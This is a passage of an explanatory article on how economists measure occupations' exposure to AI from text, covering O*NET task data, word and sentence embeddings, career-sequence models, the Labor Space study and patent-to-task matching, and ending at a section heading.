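# Measuring which occupations are exposed to AI from text, and how well the measures predict labour shocks

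## Jobs, tasks and the meaning of exposure

AI exposure is the degree to which artificial intelligence can be applied to an occupation's tasks, whether it would replace the workers or help them. Economists and computer scientists estimate it by comparing written descriptions of work with evidence of what AI can do, and most give each occupation a single score. A high score means that AI could do or assist with much of the work, but it does not establish whether anyone will lose a job, which is harder to determine. Researchers compare the scores with pay, hiring and unemployment, and policymakers consult them when deciding whom to retrain.

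### Work as a bundle of tasks

The scores rest on economists' task-based view of work, in which an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A new technology takes over some of these tasks, helps with others and leaves the rest alone. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, used this idea to explain why demand for college-educated workers had risen as computers spread. Economists already called this pattern "skill-biased technical change", but the term did not describe how computers caused it.

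Autor and colleagues call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them into a program. Computers substitute for people in routine tasks. In nonroutine problem-solving and communication they complement people, meaning that they make the human part of the work more valuable. A small model shows why both can happen at once:

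$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} \, L_N^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labour, $C$ is computer capital and $L_N$ is nonroutine labour. Routine labour and computer capital are added inside the bracket, so a firm can swap one for the other, and the wage for a unit of routine work must fall as the price of computing falls. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracket. Suppose β is one half and the firm has one unit of nonroutine labour. If cheaper computers raise the bracket from 1 to 4, the extra output from a little more nonroutine labour doubles.

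Autor and colleagues tested the model on US data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more nonroutine analytic and interactive work, and the shift was concentrated in industries that computerised quickly. They estimate that the model accounts for 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from task changes within occupations whose names stayed the same, which an exposure score based on a fixed list of tasks would miss.

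The 2003 paper's examples of nonroutine work, which included driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque, are now dated. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the field, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that AI now learns implicit rules from large bodies of data, so the line between routine and nonroutine no longer marks what a machine can do. The task-based view is still used. In its current form, a firm compares the cost of using a worker or a machine for each task and picks the cheaper. The firm still needs every task done. On a car assembly line, for example, more welding does not make up for missing brakes.

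A machine need not copy everything a worker does, either. Autor and colleagues observe that cash machines took over much of the bank teller's work, though they cannot verify a signature or chat while counting out change. Tellers moved from handling cash towards customer service.

### The descriptions that the measures read

To apply this view to a whole economy, researchers need a list of tasks for every occupation. Most take it from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The current version, O\*NET 31.0, has 1,016 occupational titles and 18,838 task statements, about twenty for each occupation with full data. It also includes ratings of tasks' importance, relevance and frequency. The information comes from workers in those jobs and from occupational experts, according to O\*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* page.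 Each quarterly update covers only some occupations (208 in version 31.0), so some entries are older than others.

The entry for customer service representatives on O\*NET OnLine, the public website, looks like this in shortened form:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Code | 43-4051.00 |
| Tasks (4 of 13) | "Check to ensure that appropriate changes were made to resolve customers' problems"; "Determine charges for services requested, collect deposits or payments, or arrange for billing"; "Refer unresolved customer grievances to designated departments for further investigation"; "Solicit sales of new or additional services or products" |
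| Essential skills | Active listening, speaking, reading comprehension, critical thinking, monitoring, writing |
| Some of the abilities | Oral comprehension, speech clarity, problem sensitivity, deductive reasoning |
| Work context | All respondents use the telephone every day; 42% deal daily with unpleasant or angry people |
| Preparation | Usually a high school diploma, then a few days to a year of training on the job |

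Another of the thirteen tasks is to read an insurance policy and work out whether it covers a loss. Only about 12% of these representatives work for insurers and related businesses, so the entry combines tasks from different jobs, and few people do all of them.

The International Labour Organization's research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) describes the usual way to turn task scores into an occupation score, which is to average them, weighting each task by its O\*NET importance rating. For example, an occupation might consist of two tasks, one of importance 4 that AI can do (score 1) and one of importance 2 that it cannot (score 0). The occupation's score would be (4 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 6, or 0.67.

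O\*NET attaches each task statement to a single occupation, even when other occupations do nearly the same work. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) gives the example of grading students' work, which is listed once for business teachers and again, in similar words, for computer science teachers. O\*NET links such tasks through 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are general enough to apply to more than one occupation.

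ESCO, the European Commission's classification of skills, competences, qualifications and occupations, is Europe's counterpart to O\*NET and is built around skills. It describes 3,039 occupations and the 13,939 skills linked to them, in 28 languages. *ESCO v1.2.1* (2025), the current version, revised occupations that had accumulated too many skills. Such faults carry over into any measure that compares occupations by their skill lists. Many studies outside the United States nevertheless use O\*NET. The ILO brief calls this transfer imperfect because people with the same job title do different things in different countries.

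Numerical codes tie the descriptions to statistics on jobs and pay. The American system is the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which is revised by a committee chaired by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS's *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* (2024) lists 23 major groups, 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 867 detailed ones. In the code 43-4051, the digits 43 stand for office and administrative support. O\*NET adds two digits to the SOC code for finer distinctions. ESCO aligns with the international classification, ISCO-08, according to Dublin Core, a metadata standards body.

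Industries have their own codes, NAICS in North America and NACE in the European Union. An occupation code describes what a person does, while an industry code describes what their employer produces, so customer service representatives work in retail, insurance, wholesale trade and nearly every other industry. Researchers convert between classification systems using tables called crosswalks, and each conversion loses some precision. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had to convert exposure scores from the 2018 SOC to the 2010 version to match them to payroll records. About 30% of those records had no job title.

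### Exposure, adoption, displacement and total employment

Public discussion often conflates four things that can change independently. Exposure concerns what a technology could do or assist with. Adoption is actual use of the technology at work. Displacement is the loss of a job or earnings because a technology reduces demand for a worker's labour or skills. The effect on total employment is the change in the number of jobs across the economy, including any that the technology helps to create.

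Nobody can observe exposure directly, so researchers infer it. Some compare the text of patents with the text of job tasks, since a patent describes what an invention does. Others collect ratings. Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts about whole occupations, while Eloundou and colleagues had both people and a language model judge single tasks. A more recent approach matches records of AI use, such as chatbot conversations, to the tasks in O\*NET. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combine such records with ratings of what is feasible and call the result "observed exposure". All of these measures are proxies, and Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls the scores "conjecture" rather than measurements.

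Customer service representatives show how much the four can differ. Most accounts rate their exposure as high. Massenkoff and McCrory place them among the most exposed occupations, along with computer programmers and financial analysts, as CMSWire's *Anthropic finds customer service reps among jobs most vulnerable to AI* reports. In August 2026, BLS combined three sets of ratings and two sets of usage records into four exposure categories. Customer service representatives are one of 206 occupations in the top category, "very high", according to TechInformed. But BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* are relative, because they are based on an occupation's rank within each source. If AI became better at every job and the ranking stayed the same, no occupation would change category.

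Adoption is much less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to 50% of US workers use AI, but that figure covers the whole workforce. The usage records behind the exposure scores cannot be used to calculate the rate for customer service, because they match conversations to tasks and, as BLS warns, do not show which occupation each user works in. A chatbot session about a disputed bill may come from the representative or from the customer. Use also tends to lag behind capability because, as BLS notes of new technology generally, employers and workers can take time to fit it into their business practices.

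The Daily Herald reported from BLS data that the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, while overall employment grew by 0.8%. The fall is consistent with displacement, but a headcount alone cannot show the cause. On its *Customer Service Representatives* page, BLS attributes the occupation's expected decline to automation in a broad sense, including self-service systems and mobile apps, and says some companies will keep in-house staff for complicated inquiries.

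BLS projects a loss of 141,800 of these jobs between 2025 and 2035, hardly more than the survey recorded in that one year. Either the year was unusual or the projection is cautious, and BLS says it adjusts for new technology conservatively. Over the same decade it expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. Employers could therefore make the whole cut without dismissing anybody, by leaving roughly one vacated post in twenty unfilled. The cut would then hurt applicants, and a count of lost jobs doesn't include people who were never hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations has fallen behind mainly because firms hire fewer of them, and much less because more of them leave or lose their jobs.

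Total employment can rise while some occupations shrink. BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that customer service employment will fall by 5.3% by 2035, while total US employment grows by 3.5%, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million. BLS projects nearly 4% growth for web developers, who are in the same "very high" exposure category as customer service representatives. Such projections are not an independent test of the exposure scores, because BLS used published scores to choose which occupations to examine for effects of AI, so some agreement between the two is built in.

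### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Matching a patent or a chatbot conversation to thousands of task statements involves too much reading to do by hand, so researchers often have a computer compare the texts as numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text or an occupation so that related items have similar vectors. Software usually learns the numbers from large amounts of text.

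The common score for closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

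Three invented occupations are enough to show the arithmetic. Each gets a number for dealing with customers, for keeping records and for using hand tools:

| Occupation | Customers | Records | Hand tools | Length of vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representative | 4 | 3 | 0 | √(16 + 9 + 0) = 5 |
| Bank teller | 3 | 4 | 0 | √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5 |
| Roofer | 1 | 0 | 5 | √(1 + 0 + 25) ≈ 5.10 |

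For the representative and the teller, the top of the fraction is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, which gives 0.96. For the representative and the roofer, the top is 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 4 and the bottom is 5 × 5.10 = 25.5, which gives about 0.16. The teller and the roofer score 3 / 25.5, or about 0.12.

Doubling all the teller's numbers to (6, 8, 0) would leave every score unchanged, because cosine similarity depends on a vector's direction, not its length. Real vectors are harder to read than these invented ones. They typically have hundreds of unlabelled positions, so nobody can look up which feature made two texts score as alike. If the vector (4, 3, 0) stood for software that answers customers and updates their records, it would score a perfect 1 against the representative, whether the software did the representative's job or helped the representative do it.

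## Turning descriptions of jobs and skills into vectors

The invented vectors for the bank teller and the roofer had three positions, each with a label someone chose. Real vectors come from software that processes text or career records, and the choice of input and method affects which occupations get similar vectors. Researchers working with text have moved from counting words to averaging word vectors, and then to neural networks that process whole sentences. Other researchers ignore descriptions and use the sequence of jobs people hold.

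### Counting words

The simplest method, bag of words, gives each word in a collection of documents its own position in the vector. For each document, the entry in that position is either a 1 if the word occurs and a 0 if it doesn't, or the number of times the word occurs. Researchers usually remove prepositions, conjunctions and similar words first because they carry little meaning.

The method fails on synonyms. Seegmiller, Papanikolaou and Schmidt (2022), in *Measuring Document Similarity With Weighted Averages of Word Embeddings*, give the example of one document containing "dog" and "cat" and another containing "puppy" and "kitten". If the positions stand for dog, cat, puppy and kitten in that order, the vectors are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Every product in the numerator of the cosine formula includes a zero, so the score is 0 even though the documents have nearly the same meaning.

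Counting words works better when the documents share a vocabulary. Patents use fairly uniform legal language, so researchers have compared them with one another this way. A patent and a job description have much less vocabulary in common. An engineer might write of an "apparatus for dispensing currency" where O\*NET describes a teller who cashes cheques, and a word count would show no overlap.

### Averaging word vectors

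The remedy is to give each word a vector of its own, with "dog" close to "puppy". Seegmiller and colleagues use a ready-made set of such vectors called GloVe. Its developers counted how often each pair of words occurs within ten words of each other in a huge body of text. A neighbour one word away adds 1 to the count, a neighbour two words away adds ½, and so on. The software then adjusts the vectors until they reproduce the counts as well as possible:

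$$x_i^{\top}\tilde{x}_k + b_i + b_k \approx \log X_{ik}$$

Here $X_{ik}$ is the count for words $i$ and $k$, $x_i$ is the vector of word $i$, $\tilde{x}_k$ is the vector of word $k$ as a neighbour, and the two $b$ terms adjust for some words being common everywhere. The vectors for "dog" and "puppy" end up close together because both words occur near words such as "vet" and "leash". Each vector has 300 numbers. Training again would produce different numbers, but the distances between words would be much the same.

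To get from words to a document, Seegmiller and colleagues add up the vectors of its words, giving more weight to the informative ones. The weights follow a formula called TF-IDF, for "term frequency–inverse document frequency":

$$X_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\,x_k, \qquad w_{ik} = \frac{c_{ik}}{\sum_j c_{ij}} \times \log\!\left(\frac{N}{n_k}\right)$$

$X_i$ is the vector for document $i$, and $c_{ik}$ is the number of times word $k$ occurs in that document. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $n_k$ is the number that contain word $k$. The fraction is large when word $k$ makes up much of the document, and the logarithm is large when few documents contain the word.

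Suppose a job description has ten words left after cleaning, and "work" and "claim" each appear twice, so both have a term frequency of 0.2. If 800 of 1,000 descriptions contain "work" and only 20 contain "claim", the logarithms are 0.22 and 3.91. Multiplying these by the term frequency gives weights of 0.04 and 0.78. The weight of "claim" in the description's vector is therefore more than seventeen times that of "work".

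Averaging word vectors corrects the similarity score in the pet example. The vectors, again invented, are (4, 1) for dog, (1, 4) for cat, (4, 2) for puppy and (2, 4) for kitten. With equal weights, the first document averages (2.5, 2.5) and the second (3, 3). These averages point in the same direction, so the score is 1, where bag of words gave 0.

When the documents come from different sources, it makes sense to calculate the logarithm separately for each source, so that "invention" gets a tiny weight in a patent, where it is boilerplate. The scores are nearly always positive because averages of this kind share common components, so a raw score of 0.6 means little by itself. Seegmiller and colleagues treat the ranking as holding most of the information. In one version of their comparison between occupations, they set every score below the 80th percentile to zero and rescaled the rest to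 run from 0 to 1.

Averaging also discards word order. Once verbs are in their base form, "software trains staff" and "staff train software" have the same vector, although only the first describes a threat to a trainer's job.

### Sentence transformers

GloVe gives each spelling one vector, so "conductor" has the same vector whether it refers to a railway worker or the leader of an orchestra. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, calculates a new vector each time a word appears, using the words around it. Google trained BERT, an early transformer it released in 2018, to predict words that had been hidden in a text.

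A sentence transformer is a network of this kind adapted to produce one vector for a whole sentence or paragraph. It typically averages the context-dependent vectors of the words, so word order affects the result. Its developers train it on pairs of texts, adjusting the network until texts that belong together have similar vectors and unrelated texts don't. The drawback is that what counts as similar depends on the training pairs. Developers may pair two texts because one paraphrases the other, because one answers a question in the other, or because both concern the same subject.

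Computing time used to be an obstacle. In 2022, Seegmiller and colleagues could use averaged word vectors to compare about 10 million patents with 700 occupations in minutes on 16 processor cores, and they estimated that BERT would take several months. This is one reason why influential patent-based measures use averaged word vectors.

Once occupations are vectors, a researcher can score them on any trait that can be described in words. Mühlbach (2021), in *occ2vec*, built occupation vectors from more than 17,000 text descriptors and another vector from a description of the trait. An occupation's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the trait's vector. Mühlbach scored occupations on charisma and emotional intelligence, and suggests the method could also measure how "green" a job is. Using a description of AI in place of the trait description gives a measure of AI exposure.

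### Vectors from career histories

Methods that learn word vectors from neighbouring words work on any sequence, including a person's job history. Two occupations get similar vectors if they appear at similar points in people's careers, regardless of how they are described.

Clement (2025), in the University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Occupations as Structural and Symbolic Units*, turned jobs into vectors using the careers of nearly the whole Danish workforce. The data are monthly official records of 4,373,896 people aged 15 to 65 between 2011 and 2022. Clement turned each career into a "sentence" in which the words are jobs. A nurse who worked in a shop while studying might become "shop assistant, education, nurse". Each job counts once however long it lasts, so the sentence records moves but not tenure. Education and unemployment of six months or more each have their own word. Clement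 then applied word2vec, a widely used program that learns vectors by predicting a word's neighbours, with a window of seven jobs. This gave each of 2,698 job labels a vector of 100 numbers.

A clustering program sorted these vectors into 311 groups of related jobs and left 355 labels ungrouped. To check the groups against an independent source, Clement used a sentence transformer to compare the official job descriptions and scored how well each grouping matched them. The career-based groups scored 1.90, compared with 1.42 for a standard method of finding groups in a network of job moves. The official classification scored 2.87, but it had an advantage because the descriptions come from that same classification. The jobs people move between therefore only partly overlap with the jobs that have similar descriptions.

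These vectors have gaps that text vectors do not. Danish employers with fewer than ten workers don't have to report occupations, and the self-employed have no occupation code, so Clement used the industry code for them. Some of the 2,698 labels therefore describe an employer's business more than a person's work. Clement also pooled twelve years of moves, which obscures any change in who moves where, including during the pandemic. A new occupation has no careers to learn from, but it can be given a text vector from a description alone.

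Vafa, Palikot and colleagues (2022), in *CAREER*, replaced word2vec with a transformer, so that the model could take account of a person's whole history. Their model, also called CAREER, predicts next year's job in two steps. It first estimates whether the person will change occupation at all, because most people don't in a given year. If the person moves, the probability of moving to occupation $j$ is

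$$p(y_t = j \mid \text{move}) = \frac{\exp(\beta_j \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{j' \neq y_{t-1}} \exp(\beta_{j'} \cdot h_t)}$$

where $h_t$ is a vector that summarises the career so far, $\beta_j$ is a vector for occupation $j$ and $y_{t-1}$ is the job the person is leaving. Two occupations with similar $\beta$ vectors are about equally likely destinations after any given career. The model never processes a job title or a description. It knows each occupation only as a number between 1 and 330.

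Vafa and colleagues trained CAREER on about 24 million American résumés, then on three much smaller surveys that represent the US population, because résumés over-represent graduates and under-represent manual workers. They measured its predictions by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a long-running survey of American families, a standard economists' model had a perplexity of 19.0, while CAREER had 14.8 without the résumés and 13.9 with them. Predictions further ahead were much less certain. For one group of younger workers, CAREER's six-year forecasts had a perplexity of 30, against 36 for the best of the older methods.

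Job titles contain information that the sequence of jobs leaves out. In *LABOR-LLM*, Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024) rewrote each survey respondent's job history as a short text resembling a résumé and trained Llama-2, a language model from Meta, to continue it. They used the probability the model gave to the words of a job title as the probability of that job. This method predicted careers better than CAREER did, but its predictions became substantially worse when they replaced the titles with numerical codes.

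The training on real careers was essential, however. Without it, the smaller version of Llama-2 had a perplexity of 362 on the family survey, which is worse than guessing at random among the 335 occupations. Its answers looked plausible, but it spread probability over job titles that were not on the list. A measure that relies on general-purpose text vectors evidently captures what job titles mean, but not how people move between jobs.

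### Labor Space

The methods so far produce vectors for one kind of thing at a time. Kim, Ahn and Park (2024), in *Labor Space*, put industries, occupations, skills and firms into a single space of 768 dimensions, so that one can measure the distance from an occupation to an industry or from a skill to a firm. They built it from 2,120 short descriptions:

| Kind of entity | Number | Source of the descriptions |
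|---|---|---|
| Industries | 308 | NAICS, at the four-digit level |
| Occupations | 1,016 | O\*NET |
| Skills | 307 | ESCO, at the third level of its skill hierarchy |
| Firms | 489 | Crunchbase, a company database, for firms in the S&P 500 share index |

Kim and colleagues started with BERT, which had been trained on general text, and trained it further in two stages. In the first, they hid words in descriptions of work and had BERT predict them, so that it would adapt to the vocabulary of the labour market. For this stage they used a larger collection than the 2,120 descriptions, including about 15,000 skills and 3,000 occupations from ESCO. A single gaming graphics card provided enough computing power.

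The second stage trains the model on which entities belong together. A loss function measures how wrong the model's current vectors are, and training changes the vectors to reduce that error. Kim and colleagues used three loss functions, each with a different kind of training example.

**Triplets from classification systems.** Each example has an anchor, a relative that shares the anchor's parent category, and a stranger that does not. Metal ore mining could be the anchor, with coal mining as its relative and department stores as the stranger. The triplet loss, in its usual form, is

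$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\bigr)$$

where $d(a,p)$ is the distance from anchor to relative, $d(a,n)$ is the distance from anchor to stranger, and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 0.5 and 1.2, the loss is 0.3. Training continues to push on this example until the stranger is at least 1 further away than the relative.

**Pairs of industries and occupations.** BLS publishes the number of workers in each occupation within each industry. Kim and colleagues converted these counts into shares and used them to set how related an industry and an occupation ought to be. The cosine similarity loss is usually

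$$L = \bigl(\cos(u,v) - y\bigr)^2$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two vectors and $y$ is the target. If an occupation makes up a large part of an industry's workforce, training pulls the two together.

**Pairs of occupations and skills.** ESCO lists which skills are essential or optional for each occupation. The multiple-negatives ranking loss takes a batch of such pairs and requires each occupation to be closer to its own skill than to the skills that came with the other occupations:

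$$L = -\log \frac{\exp\bigl(s\cos(o,k)\bigr)}{\sum_{k'} \exp\bigl(s\cos(o,k')\bigr)}$$

Here $o$ is the occupation, $k$ is one of its skills, $k'$ runs over all the skills in the batch, and $s$ is a scaling constant. Essential and optional skills count equally, so a skill that a nurse cannot work without gets the same weight as one that is only useful.

After training, the vector of an entity is the average of the vectors that BERT gives to the words in its description.

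Kim and colleagues checked the result by predicting each entity's broad category from its nearest neighbours. With three neighbours, the prediction was right for 86% of industries, 85% of firms, 80% of skills and 78% of occupations, far above chance. But they had drawn the training triplets from the same categories, so the training had already pulled members of each category together. The check shows that the training worked, but it can't show that the distances match anything outside the classification systems.

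### Axes and vector arithmetic

Because all the entities share a space, Kim and colleagues can place them along an axis between two ideas. For example, they subtract the vector for manufacturing from the vector for healthcare and social assistance. An entity's position on this axis is the cosine similarity between its vector and the resulting difference vector. Machinists and welders are near the manufacturing end, and midwives and nannies are near the healthcare end. Among firms, the steelmaker Steel Dynamics is near the manufacturing end, and the pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health is near the healthcare end.

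PayPal, a payments company, also scores towards the healthcare end. The earlier three-number vectors show how this can happen. The arrow from the roofer (1, 0, 5) to the bank teller (3, 4, 0) is (2, 4, −5). The customer service representative (4, 3, 0) scores 20 / (5 × 6.71), or 0.60, on this axis. An archivist with the vector (0, 5, 0), who never meets a customer, also scores 0.60. An entity can score high because it resembles one end of the axis or because it is unlike the other, so PayPal may score towards the healthcare end because it is unlike a steel mill.

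Kim and colleagues also add and subtract whole entities. They start with the vector for Amazon, subtract the industry that contains web search portals and add department stores. The nearest firm to the result is Walmart, which suggests that the directions in the space carry some meaning. But a memorable analogy is easy to find among 489 well-known firms and 308 industries. A fair test would fix a long list of analogies in advance and count how many are correct.

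### Labor Space as a measure of AI exposure

Labor Space can turn any written description into a vector, including a description of a technology. Kim and colleagues used written definitions of ten AI applications, including image recognition, translation, speech recognition and playing video games. They averaged the ten vectors and scored the exposure of each occupation and industry as the cosine similarity between its vector and that average.

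The scores correlated with the Felten index, an earlier set of exposure scores built with human ratings, at 0.47 for occupations and 0.51 for industries. Scores based only on the definition of language modelling correlated with the matching version of the Felten index at 0.59 for occupations and 0.51 for industries. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For occupations, this is about 22% in the general comparison and 35% in the one for language modelling, so the measures agree in broad outline but disagree about many individual occupations.

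Even this agreement partly reflects shared inputs, because the ten definitions come from the Felten index and both measures use O\*NET to describe occupations. More importantly, the Felten index is also an estimate. If both measures gave high scores to jobs that involve a lot of language, they would correlate well whether or not AI later changed those jobs. Kim and colleagues leave the accuracy of their scores as "a future endeavor" and report no comparison with employment, pay or hiring.

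Some of the results seem to reflect shared subject matter more than exposure. The ten firms most exposed to AI include the video-game publishers Take-Two and Electronic Arts, probably because one of the ten definitions is about playing video games. Celanese, a chemicals company, ranks tenth for language modelling. Google and its parent Alphabet are listed as separate firms and rank sixth and third for AI, because the scores are based on the firms' descriptions, which differ. Financial occupations and industries get low scores, although Massenkoff and McCrory's usage-based measure puts financial analysts among the most exposed occupations.

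Kim and colleagues also make the larger claim that vector arithmetic can estimate the effects of an economic shock and its "ripple effect across the labor market". The evidence doesn't support this. Suppose that a region's car plants close. Labor Space can list the occupations, skills and industries nearest to car manufacturing, which might be sensible places to look for trouble. It can't estimate how many jobs are at stake or how long the effects would take to arrive, because the space represents neither. Nor can it distinguish neighbours that lose from neighbours that gain. A parts supplier would lose orders, while a machine shop that had struggled to hire might welcome the laid-off machinists, yet both could be equally close to car manufacturing in Labor Space. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, whereas a car plant's closure may ruin a seat manufacturer whose own closure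 would barely affect the plant.

The ripple appears to travel mostly along links that Kim and colleagues put in. Labor Space was trained on employment shares and on the ESCO skills listed for each occupation, so industries should sit near the occupations they employ, and occupations near their skills. The BLS table already shows how many people a shrinking industry employs in each occupation. Labor Space could add something where no table exists, for example between a firm and a skill, but nobody has checked those links. A proper test would check whether the nearest neighbours changed more than distant ones after a past shock with a known date. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), a later exposure index, takes a step in that direction by comparing its skill-based vectors with common career moves.

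### How much the choice of model matters

All these methods require an embedding model, and researchers can reasonably choose different ones. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. When Seegmiller and colleagues used the similarity of task descriptions to predict moves between occupations, replacing GloVe with FastText, another set of pretrained word vectors, made the predictions only slightly worse. A topic model, which sorts words into themes, did much worse when they trained it on the roughly 700 descriptions alone, because that is too little text to learn from. This is a good argument for using vectors pretrained on billions of words.

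Other tests found larger differences. Athey and colleagues used six general-purpose models to turn career histories from surveys into vectors, then used each model's vectors to predict a person's next job. On the family survey, perplexity (lower is better) ranged from 9.8 for a small Llama model to 11.2 for OpenAI's text-embedding model, compared with 8.6 for CAREER. A Llama model with 13 billion parameters did worse than a newer one with 1 billion, so larger models were not always better. The same models ranked best and worst in all three surveys, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

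In *VEUCTOR*, the most systematic study, Colombo, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) used about 4.5 million online job advertisements from the 27 EU countries and the United Kingdom. For each country, they trained 108 FastText models on the same advertisements, varying only technical settings such as vector length and the number of passes through the text. Training the more than 3,000 models took 142 machine-days. They then used a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, to measure whether pairs of occupations that sit close together in the ESCO hierarchy also had similar vectors.

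| Country or model | Best of 108 | Worst of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.381 | 0.150 |
| Spain | 0.335 | 0.054 |
| United Kingdom | 0.269 | 0.071 |
| Sweden | 0.083 | −0.105 |
| Bulgaria | 0.070 | −0.176 |

In Spain, changing only the settings could reduce the correlation from moderate to almost zero. In Bulgaria, the worst model tended to place related occupations further apart than unrelated ones. No combination of settings was best everywhere, so a researcher can't rely on the settings that worked in another country.

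Even the best scores are low, which may be partly because of the ESCO groups used to test the vectors. Colombo and colleagues point out that ESCO puts data engineers and data scientists in one group, although a data engineer's work is often closer to a database designer's. A model that learned this from job advertisements would score lower as a result.

Colombo and colleagues also tested four large pre-trained sentence-embedding models on the British occupations. These scored between 0.183 and 0.246, below the 0.269 of the best model trained on job advertisements. They attribute the difference to the wealth of information about roles and skills in the advertisements. But the comparison slightly favours their model, because they chose it from 108 candidates by its score on this same test and tested each pre-trained model only once. That selection alone could explain the 0.023 gap between their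 model and the best pre-trained one.

To see whether this affects conclusions about work, Colombo and colleagues used the vectors to describe each occupation's bundle of skills. The bundles from the best and worst models differed clearly, and at the 1% level of statistical significance, in the countries they examined. Comparing the extremes exaggerates the risk for someone who picks sensible settings, but without a test like theirs a researcher can't tell which end of the range a model is at.

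Comparing countries also requires aligning their models. Separately trained models have unrelated axes, so the vector for "nurse" in an Italian model cannot be compared directly with the one in a Polish model. Colombo and colleagues used words with stable meanings as anchors and rotated each country's vector space until its anchors lined up with those in the British model. The choice of embedding model still affected the skill bundles, but the alignment settings made no detectable difference.

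Labor Space has not been through a comparison of this kind. Kim and colleagues built it on BERT alone, and they acknowledge that BERT's biases and limits carry over to the results. One safeguard would be to rebuild the scores with several models and publish the range of ranks for each occupation. An occupation that ranked near the top with every model would at least owe its position to its description rather than to the choice of model. If changing the model moved an occupation from the top tenth to the middle, it would have no reliable score.

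## Matching patents to job tasks

Labor Space compared occupations with ten written definitions of AI applications. The definitions are undated, so researchers can't use them to tell when a technology arrived or what happened to workers afterwards. Patents are more useful for this because inventors must describe what their inventions do, and the patent office publishes each description with a filing date, an issue date and the owner's name. Researchers can count how many patents each year have descriptions that resemble a job's tasks, then look at pay and employment in the years that followed.

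Patents also differ from expert opinions about what machines could do in principle. Meindl, Frank and Mendonça (2021), in *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution*, treat patents as a record of what existing technology can do. This slightly overstates the evidence, because an inventor can patent a machine that never works well enough to sell. But a patent does show that someone had a specific method and thought it worth protecting.

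Patent dates can show when an occupation became more exposed to a technology. In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023, revised November 2025), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues found that patents resembling the routine tasks of order clerks, who process customers' purchases, surged in the 1990s as online shopping developed. The clerks' hourly wages later fell by about 20% relative to those of other clerical workers. An exposure score without dates would have been the same before and after the surge.

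### From pairs of words to single tasks

In 2019 the economist Michael Webb matched patents to job tasks by comparing pairs of verbs and nouns. A doctor's task of diagnosing a patient's condition becomes "diagnose condition", and Webb looked for similar pairs in patents for robots, software and AI. Since a patent might contain "diagnose disease" instead, he replaced specific words with more general ones from a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Both phrases then become "diagnose state". Using these matches to measure exposure, Webb found that earlier automation technologies had reduced employment in exposed occupations.

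Verb-noun pairs are easy to inspect, and they focus on actions, which suits a measure of what machines can do. But they leave out context. Meindl and colleagues point out that diagnosing a patient's condition and diagnosing a machine's condition are different activities, yet both reduce to the pair "diagnose, condition". Averaged word vectors can distinguish them because "patient" and "machine" shift the average in different directions.

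An early version of Kogan and colleagues' measure used averaged vectors and joined all of an occupation's task statements into one text before comparing it with patents. Meindl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a barber, whose tasks include sterilising scissors, shampooing hair and selling lotions. The joined text is full of words such as "hair", "shampoo" and "lotion", so the closest patents are likely to be for hair products, such as a new conditioner, that don't do any of the barber's work. The words about hair also obscure minor tasks such as bookkeeping, which software can do.

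To solve this, they matched each task separately. But a task is described in a single sentence, so one word can decide the result. Their example is a task that includes making cost estimates for car designs, which might match a patent for a cost-efficient car. To give the activity more weight, they added the other tasks that O\*NET lists under the same detailed work activity, here "estimate operational costs", while still counting the original task's words most heavily. They also deleted references to tools, so that a search for ways to monitor a geothermal plant would find patents using any kind of equipment.

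Meindl and colleagues compared about 23,000 task entries with 15.3 million patents filed between 1970 and 2020, which makes about 350 billion pairs. The average similarity was 0.02. After reading samples of the matches, they kept only pairs at least nine standard deviations above the average, a score of about 0.2. This threshold still left hundreds of patents for a task, and it linked 75% of the patents to at least one task.

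They then separated patents for connected devices, AI and related digital technologies from the rest. Manual tasks, including those in construction and production, mainly matched the older technologies. The newer digital technologies seemed to reduce job growth, but only 10 to 20 years after the patents were filed.

### How Kogan and colleagues calculate exposure

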